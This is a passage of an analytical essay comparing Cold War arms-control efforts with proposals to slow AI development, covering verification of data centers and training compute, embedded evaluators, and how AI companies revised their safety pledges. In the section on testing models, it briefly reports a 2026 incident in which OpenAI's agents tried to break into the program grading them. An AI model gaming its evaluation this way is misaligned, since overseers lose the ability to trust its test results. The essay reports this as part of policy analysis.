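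Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought the American plan was unfair because it asked the Soviet Union to do so. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe, who recount this in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), call it a hidden American veto.

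An earlier American report, by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had proposed that the authority spread its plants among several countries, so that no one country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed. Baruch kept this partial safeguard. It resembles Patell and Guest's proposal that the United States keep some of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. But the plants couldn't reassure anyone until they were built, and the two sides disagreed about what to do before then.

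Baruch also added penalties. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the Acheson-Lilienthal report had deliberately left them out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the argument over the veto was worth having, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war, with or without a vote.

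At the end of December, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it was never adopted.

A fairer order of steps probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were criticizing the Soviet proposals for ignoring international control. Molotov suggested adding inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed within two days. This concession may only have been a way to look more reasonable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

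Many American officials also saw little need to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and good uranium to build a bomb soon. But the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

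Another difficulty was that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is rare. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had several problems, any of which might have been fatal. We therefore can't infer from its failure how Stalin would have responded to a leader that gave something up first.

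### Stopping nuclear tests

The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, but it was the first to announce a halt to testing, on March 31, 1958. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. The United States and Britain went ahead with their tests that summer, then offered to stop for a year from October 31 if the Soviet Union did too. The Soviet Union tested until November 3, and then none of the three countries tested for almost three years.

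This moratorium on nuclear testing had no treaty, inspectors or penalties. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States no longer considered itself bound, though he promised to give notice before testing again. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It exploded dozens more that autumn, including the largest ever.

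The Soviet Union gained several months by preparing its tests in secret, like a cheating firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Other countries could detect the explosions but not the preparations. The United States managed an underground test within about two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, but didn't begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

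In the same year the American psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which recommended that the United States try to reverse the arms race by small steps of its own. He called the method GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". It works as follows:

- a government announces a small concession in advance and explains that it is part of a wider policy;
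- it invites the other side to respond in kind, but makes the concession on schedule without waiting for a promise;
- the step has to be one the other side can check, and small enough to leave the government able to defend itself;
- it continues with further steps for a while even if there is no response, takes larger ones if the other side reciprocates, and resists firmly if the other side tries to exploit them.

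Schelling's mistrustful donors also proceed in small steps, but each waits for the other to pay before paying again. Osgood's government takes several steps before it gets an answer, because a suspicious rival will probably dismiss the first as a trick. Quek's survey suggests that Osgood was right to expect this, since most kinds of threat were no more believable with a small cost than with no cost. But a government planning to cheat could also take small steps, since it would give up little. The steps show that it is willing to start, and the rival still has to watch whether it continues when they require larger sacrifices.

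On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. He made this pledge without negotiating for anything in return. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, and on June 20 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On July 2 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a ban on all tests except those underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5.

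The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later presented these events as a successful trial of an approach like Osgood's. Kennedy's announcement fits Osgood's rules, but there are other explanations for the Soviet response. Khrushchev had agreed to the talks before Kennedy announced them in the speech. Both countries had finished large series of tests in 1962, so neither gave up much by pausing. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev was quarreling with China.

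The United States and Britain had already proposed a partial test ban in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Khrushchev accepted much the same terms a year later, so something other than the terms must have changed his government's mind. Kennedy's speech may have contributed, but so may the Cuban missile crisis. At most, the 1963 agreement shows that a small first step can help two governments that are already looking for a way out of a race. It is a poor test of whether such a step can persuade a rival that still wants to race.

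The treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them. A column in The New Indian Express from September 2026 points out that other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, but not underground ones. A complete ban would have needed inspections on the ground. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Leaving out underground tests ended that dispute, but it also allowed the weapons programs to continue, and both countries tested underground for decades. France and China didn't sign, and both went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the arms race.

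### Giving up germ weapons without asking for anything

President Nixon went further than Osgood had recommended. On November 25, 1969, he announced that the United States, which had an advanced biological weapons program, would give up the weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. He set no conditions, and the United States had destroyed the weapons by 1973.

The United States gave up little military power by renouncing germ weapons. They act slowly and unpredictably, and the country already had thousands of nuclear warheads, which could still deter an attack if the Soviet Union cheated. Germ weapons were also cheap enough for poorer countries to build, so the United States had an interest in making them unacceptable.

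At first the offer seemed to have worked. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to ban the biological ones separately. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It had no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

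The Soviet government then built a huge secret biological weapons program, much of it under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

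Nixon kept his promise to end the American biological weapons program, but the Soviet Union had no way to be sure of it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and assumed the American program had gone underground. That may be an excuse, since a government that wanted the weapons could have found another. But laboratories that make vaccines can look much like laboratories that make weapons, so even an honest government would have found it hard to prove that it had stopped.

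The United States survived being cheated for almost two decades because it had other ways to defend itself. A leader that held back on AI might not be as well protected if its rival could use a secret project to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### What five cases can prove

The Washington treaty refutes the claim that an arms race can never be restrained. Three rivals with no authority above them scrapped ships and kept to a limit on battleships for more than a decade. But the share of successes among these five cases is not a reliable estimate of how often restraint works. The cases are well known because someone made a striking offer, and they leave out leaders that never made one and races that faded for lack of money.

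The cases also cannot isolate the effect of the leader's offer. Japan accepted Hughes's terms partly to save money, and Khrushchev had many reasons to sign in 1963. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even the Baruch Plan, which involved many committees and proposals, as essentially one observation. They suggest studying how people made decisions during it instead of relying on its outcome.

The cases show which conditions are insufficient more clearly than which are sufficient. The German and British governments could see each other's battleships, but that didn't help when Germany wanted to catch up. Nixon's unconditional promise didn't stop a rival that could cheat in secret. Hughes and Kennedy succeeded where rivals could check the main promise and had their own reasons to want a limit, but two successes can't show that these conditions are always enough.

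Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways AI differs from early nuclear technology. Outsiders can detect nuclear tests and large missiles more easily than progress in AI. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, but nobody can yet see a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. The dangers of AI are also harder to picture than those of a bomb that has destroyed two cities. Some differences make agreement easier, though. Today's great powers know more about each other, and in Zaidi and Dafoe's view their economic systems are less opposed than in 1946.

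The column in The New Indian Express applies the point about detection to the 2026 proposals for a speed limit on self-improving AI. Satellites could count the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in the 1970s, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Hughes faced a milder form of this problem with aircraft and left them out of his proposal.

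Writers on AI draw different lessons from Baruch's failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, blames states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and argues that future agreements should make doing so easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be more feasible than a single authority with a monopoly. The second lesson fits the other cases better, because the limits that held covered battleships or atmospheric tests and left much else unrestricted. But each also left rivals free to compete in other ways, and a partial agreement on AI might leave out the dangerous part.

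All five offers came from governments, which could cancel the weapons they had ordered. Hughes could offer to scrap fifteen unfinished ships because they belonged to the United States Navy. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies do most of the work on AI and are likely to continue whatever governments do. An American president making a similar offer about AI would first need the power to stop companies that are building it for themselves.

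## What rivals can check when a leader promises to slow down

A rival that relies on a leader's promise to slow down must be able to tell if the leader breaks it. Companies own most of the computers and models the rival would have to check, and they keep much of their work secret for good reasons.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think states refuse arms agreements because the inspectors who check compliance also learn things an enemy could use, such as where to aim a strike or whom to recruit as a spy. They point out that fear of cheating can't fully explain arms races, since two states could save a lot of money by agreeing not to arm, and each could prove it was complying by letting the other's inspectors in.

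In one model of arms control, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to detect cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. If inspections revealed only cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Suppose that secret racing gains the leader 3 if the follower misses it and costs the leader 2 if the follower catches it. The follower then has to catch at least 60% of violations. It can catch 30% with its own satellites and spies, and every further 10 percentage points requires inspections that reveal secrets worth 1 to it. If keeping the deal is worth 4 to the follower, inspections can raise the detection rate to 70% before it would rather exploit what it has learned. Any rate from 60% to 70% therefore works. If the secrets are worth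 2 for every 10 points, the follower turns on the leader once the rate passes 50%, and no deal is possible. (All these numbers are invented.)

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three different settings. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the limits on battleships succeeded because navies could check them by ordinary espionage. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, though the superpowers accepted inspections when they thought these would reveal little else.

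The cases show that governments worried about the trade-off, but they don't always show that it decided the outcome. Iraq had hidden parts of its programs for years after the 1991 Gulf War, which gave the United States another reason for distrust.

In AI, the trade-off could be severe. An inspector who copied a leader's model weights would give a rival the leader's system, and one who learned its training methods would help the rival catch up. A list of data centers could also help a rival choose targets to attack. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky where civilian companies own the sites and the press is free, as in the United States. Military data centers would be harder to open to inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let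 sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and less on foreign inspectors, but it concedes that some countries may find this unfair.

### Finding the large data centers

Rivals can most easily check whether a large data center exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how a verifier could start with building permits, company documents and sales records, then look for cooling equipment in satellite images. A data center with 10,000 standard Nvidia AI chips (H100s) uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. Electricity records help less, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock.

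In a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, a program for spotting data centers found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit of about 10,000 chips mainly on this test, though they accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The treaty proposal gives a similar limit and estimates that governments could locate large data centers within days or weeks. It says that detection is uncertain for sites with 1,000 chips and that those with fewer than 100 would probably be difficult to find. These estimates assume nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a verifier could completely rule out even a site with 100,000 chips, though it would be hard to conceal.

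Verifiers can also count chips. Under the treaty proposal, each country would have 120 days to move its large chip clusters into declared facilities. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would register the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center. This is feasible because few companies make advanced chips or the specialized memory they need, though China's growing chip industry makes it harder.

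Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has linked only 15% of them to a specific facility. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would still leave around a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is very high.

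### Checking what the chips are doing

The same data center can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how a verifier could tell the difference:

1. The operator declares what its chips have been doing and keeps records of the code, data and models involved.
2. The verifier reruns parts of this work on computers that both sides trust and checks that the results match.
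3. Power meters or other sensors show roughly how much work the chips did in total.
4. The verifier compares the total with the declared work and investigates any gap.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including this one, and think a complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
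| Security features in chips | chips record traces of their own activity | unsolved security problems; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | total work is compared with declared work | could be added to existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
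| Whistleblower programs | employees report violations | ready, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | ready, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | agencies use spies and intercepted communications | already in use, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

They conclude that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have built prototypes and tested them against attacks. They recommend pilot programs to do this.

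A 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes many of the same checks, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals. It calls for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices on and around the chips, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The eight proposals overlap heavily, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on detecting hidden ones.

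The treaty proposal cites an estimate of two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand covert cheating by a state, with less secure versions available in months. Until then, the proposal relies on continuous physical inspection. If inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Coe and Vaynman consider the budget for inspectors negligible next to the cost of an arms race, but idle chips could be very expensive.

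A leader may not have years to wait. The conference version of the treaty proposal estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An offer to slow down now would therefore have to rely on inspectors and employees.

How well these checks work also depends on the limit the parties choose. The treaty proposal would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Before a run that needs approval could begin, the developer would have to report its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree. By the proposal's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level.

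If a declared data center has 100,000 H100s and sensors can account for their work to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unaccounted for. Those chips could reach the banned level in a little over two days, but they would need more than six years to reach a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this higher limit to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which proposes that AI hardware report its use both to the custodian responsible for it and directly to an international agency. The higher limit is much easier to verify, but it also allows much more capable models.

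Training is easier to control than other uses of AI. With the methods of 2025, it needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by limiting those connections. But a company could still use a finished model to do AI research. The treaty proposal said in 2025 that existing models probably couldn't contribute much to that research, and warned that monitoring would get harder if they improved. By September 2026, according to The New Indian Express, Dario Amodei was arguing that AI was already building its successors.

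### Testing models before release

Checking a leader's promise not to build models beyond a certain capability requires testing its unreleased models. Baker and colleagues explain that testing public products isn't enough, because it misses models that a company uses only internally, and a dishonest developer might recognize the tests and alter the answers. A verifier therefore needs to confirm that the model it tests came from a declared training run, run agreed tests on it under secure conditions, and repeat them as training continues. It also has to account for the company's other chips, because the company could submit a weak model and hide a stronger one.

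Embedded evaluators could do much of this checking. With access like an employee's, they could see which models exist, test them before release, read internal plans and ask staff about anything that looked odd. They could tell rivals whether the company had kept its promise without revealing its weights or methods. This would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. It would also shorten the delay before rivals learn of a breach, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But rivals would have to trust the evaluators, who could still miss work that the company hid from them.

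The New Indian Express doubts that the evaluators in Amodei's September 2026 proposal would be independent enough. Amodei compares them to bank examiners, but a bank examiner works for the regulator. The company would invite the evaluators, hire them under contract and keep a "narrow" power to remove material from their reports. The newspaper also reports that David Sacks, a critic of the plan, objects that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. A competitor could reasonably want someone else to choose the evaluators, even though these ties don't show that METR would hide a violation.

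Under the treaty proposal, the United States and China would each supply auditors to high-risk organizations, so a rival wouldn't have to trust auditors chosen by the organization itself. This would reassure a rival more but also carry a greater risk of spying. American nuclear power offers a domestic precedent, as the regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial plant.

Even honest evaluators can get a wrong result. According to the newspaper, METR investigated the 2026 incident at OpenAI and found that the company's agents had tried to break into the program that was grading them. Evaluators therefore have to protect the test from the model as well as from the company. Baker and colleagues also warn that existing tests are limited and that passing one doesn't prove a model is safe.

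### Measuring how fast AI improves AI

Amodei bases his model for a speed limit on self-improving AI on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that outsiders can't measure how fast AI improves itself the way they counted missiles, so the limit would need "a speedometer nobody has built".

One reply is to limit something verifiers can count, such as the computing power a company uses for training and experiments. Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game such limits. Better algorithms also let a developer do more with the same chips, sometimes suddenly. According to the treaty proposal, the transformer design behind most current language models by itself cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about seven. A cap on computing power could therefore slow AI down without holding it to any particular speed,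 so the treaty proposal would also restrict research and allow only approved methods in larger training runs.

Evaluators inside a company could instead measure results by giving successive models the same tests. But they would need time to tell a real change in the pace of progress from measurement error. Suppose an agreement allows a gain of 10 points a year on some test, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 2.8 points. After three months, a company at the limit should have gained 2.5 points and one going twice as fast should have gained 5, a difference too small to establish a breach. After a year, the gains should be 10 and 20, and the breach would be fairly clear, but the faster company would already have made an extra year's worth of permitted progress.

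Company records could also show how much of the research AI was doing. That would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't show how fast the research was moving. If AI wrote all the code but its experiments still had to wait for chips, progress might hardly speed up.

The objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that rivals can check only from outside. A company with embedded evaluators could give its competitors a rough measure, though rather late. Two states would first have to agree on what to measure, and then give each other the same access to their most secret laboratories.

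### Looking for secret projects

A leader can show inspectors everything it has declared and still be hiding an undeclared project. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater will choose the route least likely to get it caught. If inspectors would detect 95% of violations in declared data centers but only 40% of hidden projects, a cheater will build a hidden project, and better inspections of the declared sites won't help catch it.

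Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of verification do. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system keeps falling by about two-thirds each year, as the treaty proposal estimates, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today will need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A site of today's size is hard to hide, but by then inspectors will struggle to find it. If they track all new chips, they mainly need to find those made before the agreement began, but those chips become more useful to a cheater as algorithms improve.

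People may be easier to find than chips. The treaty proposal estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. It would have inspectors interview researchers and track where they work, and it suggests that states offer whistleblowers asylum and money. An employee's government could watch the interviews to prevent misconduct, but its presence might make the employee less willing to talk.

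A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if many people work on it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 99% chance of being reported that year, while one with 20 people has an 18% chance. A state could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. A project would also need fewer people if AI did more of the research.

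Detecting concealment can depend heavily on luck. In Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq, the United States learned about hidden parts of the country's weapons programs when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. When no more evidence appeared, American intelligence agencies still concluded that Iraq was hiding something, partly because it had done so before. A state with a history of concealment may therefore be unable to clear itself even when it has nothing left to hide.

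### What companies and states can prove

A company can prove more to a competitor under the same government than a state can prove to a rival state. The government can search buildings, demand records and protect employees who report violations. The two companies can also accept an evaluator who sees the secrets of both and keeps them confidential. The table gives a rough judgment for each promise, based on current methods.

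| Promise | Company to a domestic competitor | State to a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Build no more large data centers | yes, with records and site visits | mostly, for sites with more than about 10,000 chips that nobody has hidden |
| Stay below a limit on training | probably, for known chips and a high limit | for declared chips only, with inspectors on site |
| Stay below a limit on capability | partly, for models the evaluators can find | only if the rival's inspectors can test its models |
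| Keep AI's self-improvement below a set speed | roughly, and after a delay | not at present |
| Run no secret project | probably for a large project, if the government will investigate | no, though it can make one harder to hide |

An American company's proof is worth less to a foreign government, which would need assurances from Washington that covered the whole country.

None of these checks can verify a promise not to exploit a victory, because inspectors can report what a state has built but not what its leaders will want once nobody can resist them.

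## AI companies' pledges to stop or hold back, and what became of them

Checking whether a leader keeps its promise is useful only if the promise stays the same. Since 2018, leading AI companies have published promises to stop or hold back, almost all of them about developing AI more slowly. The companies themselves announced changes to most of these promises, so no inspectors were needed to discover them.

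### A promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI said it feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

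OpenAI would have to act on the promise in its Charter only when it was behind. Such a promise could still help a leader that wanted to be careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a follower that bound itself to full safety would let the leader be fully safe too, and both would gain. But a leader could rely on the Charter only if it knew that it qualified, and OpenAI alone would decide that.

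OpenAI has never announced that a rival qualified. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. OpenAI could reply that it expects to build AGI first, and as long as it expects that, it can keep this promise without acting on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, cites an interview in which Sam Altman said he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

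OpenAI became a more conventional business in October 2025, when its nonprofit parent turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a renewed commitment to step aside, but added that the clause isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

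*Our principles*, which Altman (2026) published the following April, also lacked the clause, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman instead expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026 with the clause intact, so OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, but it has not explained how it would carry it out either.

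### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was more specific. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced those safeguards. Anthropic itself would test whether a model had reached a new level. No outsider could enforce the policy, and Anthropic's board could change it after consulting a trust the company had set up.

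At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said, "I think our commitments have held up pretty well," though he added "fingers crossed". He also said that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial costs.

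If his account is right, Anthropic gave up a valuable opportunity without having promised to. The delay is better evidence of its intentions than a written policy would have been, but it didn't stop OpenAI from starting the race.

Eleven months after Amodei's remark, Anthropic dropped the 2023 promise. Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from what the company will do, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also introduces a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which sets goals for safety work, and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review.

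Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over two years, and that it made the change to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new condition also addresses an old worry that if one developer stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

Anthropic had always been open about its right to revise the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Many readers still took the policy for a firm promise, and the newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

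The research organization GovAI was more sympathetic in its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't follow in practice. But it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

Both readings fit what happened. Anthropic never announced a pause under the old policy, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped when stopping would have hurt the company. Under either reading, the change would have let down a competitor that had slowed down because of the promise. The change also didn't require a new leader, since Amodei was in charge throughout.

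Anthropic's remaining promise is to use any significant lead it has to pause. A policy like this wouldn't require any company to pause when the front-runners are close together, which is when the race is most dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The promise could still matter if Anthropic were far ahead, but Anthropic would judge for itself whether it was.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

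OpenAI had made part of its safety policy conditional on its rivals ten months earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards it requires for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Another developer might release a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements, provided that:

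- it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says "we may adjust our requirements" and then lists the same conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. Not For Private Gain's 2026 account of OpenAI's retreats from the framework mentions no use of the clause.

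Google DeepMind (2025) used looser wording in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This wording sets no minimum and doesn't require anyone to have released a dangerous system. Google DeepMind has also changed the framework often, publishing four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, the last without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

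OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wordings could have different effects. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and two companies with OpenAI's clause both stand at 80. Neither can cite the other to justify weaker safeguards, because the clause requires a company to stay above any rival it cites. But if a third company releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 30, both may lower theirs to just above 30. The least careful company would then set the minimum for all three, unless the others decided that following it would add too much risk. Under Google DeepMind's wording, two companies could each wait for the other to adopt the safeguards, as in a stag hunt.

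OpenAI's clause weakens a promise less when the company making it is a clear leader. If no rival can build a system as dangerous as the leader's, none can have released one, so the leader has no excuse to lower its safeguards until a follower catches up. Until then, the clause could discourage followers from cutting corners, because they would know the leader might do the same. This deterrent works only if followers believe the leader will otherwise keep to its framework.

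In the framework, OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches "Critical" capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The promise doesn't mention rivals. In cybersecurity, Critical capability includes breaking into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a model with Critical capability.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after a model called Astra neared the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% more computing power. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, but classified the model as Critical before it had updated the framework. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have specified in advance. The promise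 probably had some effect on OpenAI's conduct, but OpenAI itself decided what would count as adequate.

### Who held the stake

The buyer in Schelling's house example made his bet with another person, so he couldn't change its terms alone. The companies staked their reputations on their pledges but kept the power to rewrite those pledges. By April 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy five times. It described the latest changes as minor clarifications, such as a clearer definition of when AI is speeding up AI research (Anthropic, 2026).

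A company that breaks a written promise can expect anger from employees, customers and the press. If it rewrites the promise first, it may face some of the same anger, but it can say it has learned from experience, and sometimes that will be true. A rival can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat, especially if the change comes just as the promise becomes hard to keep.

A company could make a promise more credible by giving somebody else a say in whether to change it. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this to some extent through their corporate structures.

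### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. A chief executive who ignored the company's public mission could therefore lose the board's support, even if investors were happy. But the trust doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and didn't prevent the change, though the trustees may have agreed with it.

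OpenAI's structure creates obligations that a court can enforce. Under the agreement with the California attorney general, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A court in San Francisco settles disputes over the agreement, which ends only if both sides consent in writing.

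The table shows what this makes difficult.

| If OpenAI wants to | it must first |
|---|---|
| take down the Charter | get the attorney general to agree, or risk a lawsuit |
| change the company's stated mission | get the nonprofit's written approval, after the nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' notice |
| end the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors | do the same |
| release a model that the safety committee has halted | persuade the committee to lift the halt |
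| weaken the Preparedness Framework | probably persuade the same committee, depending on a contract that isn't public |
| keep competing with a project that the Charter says it should assist | do nothing that the agreement spells out |

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had met no resistance, and that its requests for information had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain described this as encouraging, but the reasons for the delays and their length are not public. Even if the committee can delay a release, it may not be able to stop the company from training a more capable model.

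Its independence is also limited. In September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's. Delaware News (2025) announced that the nonprofit would have at least two such directors within a year, but a month before the deadline OpenAI had not named the second. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had its own staff to oversee the company.

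Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. If every share had one vote and the nonprofit voted its original 26% against removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to be in favor. The nonprofit has its own financial reason to want growth, because it receives more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

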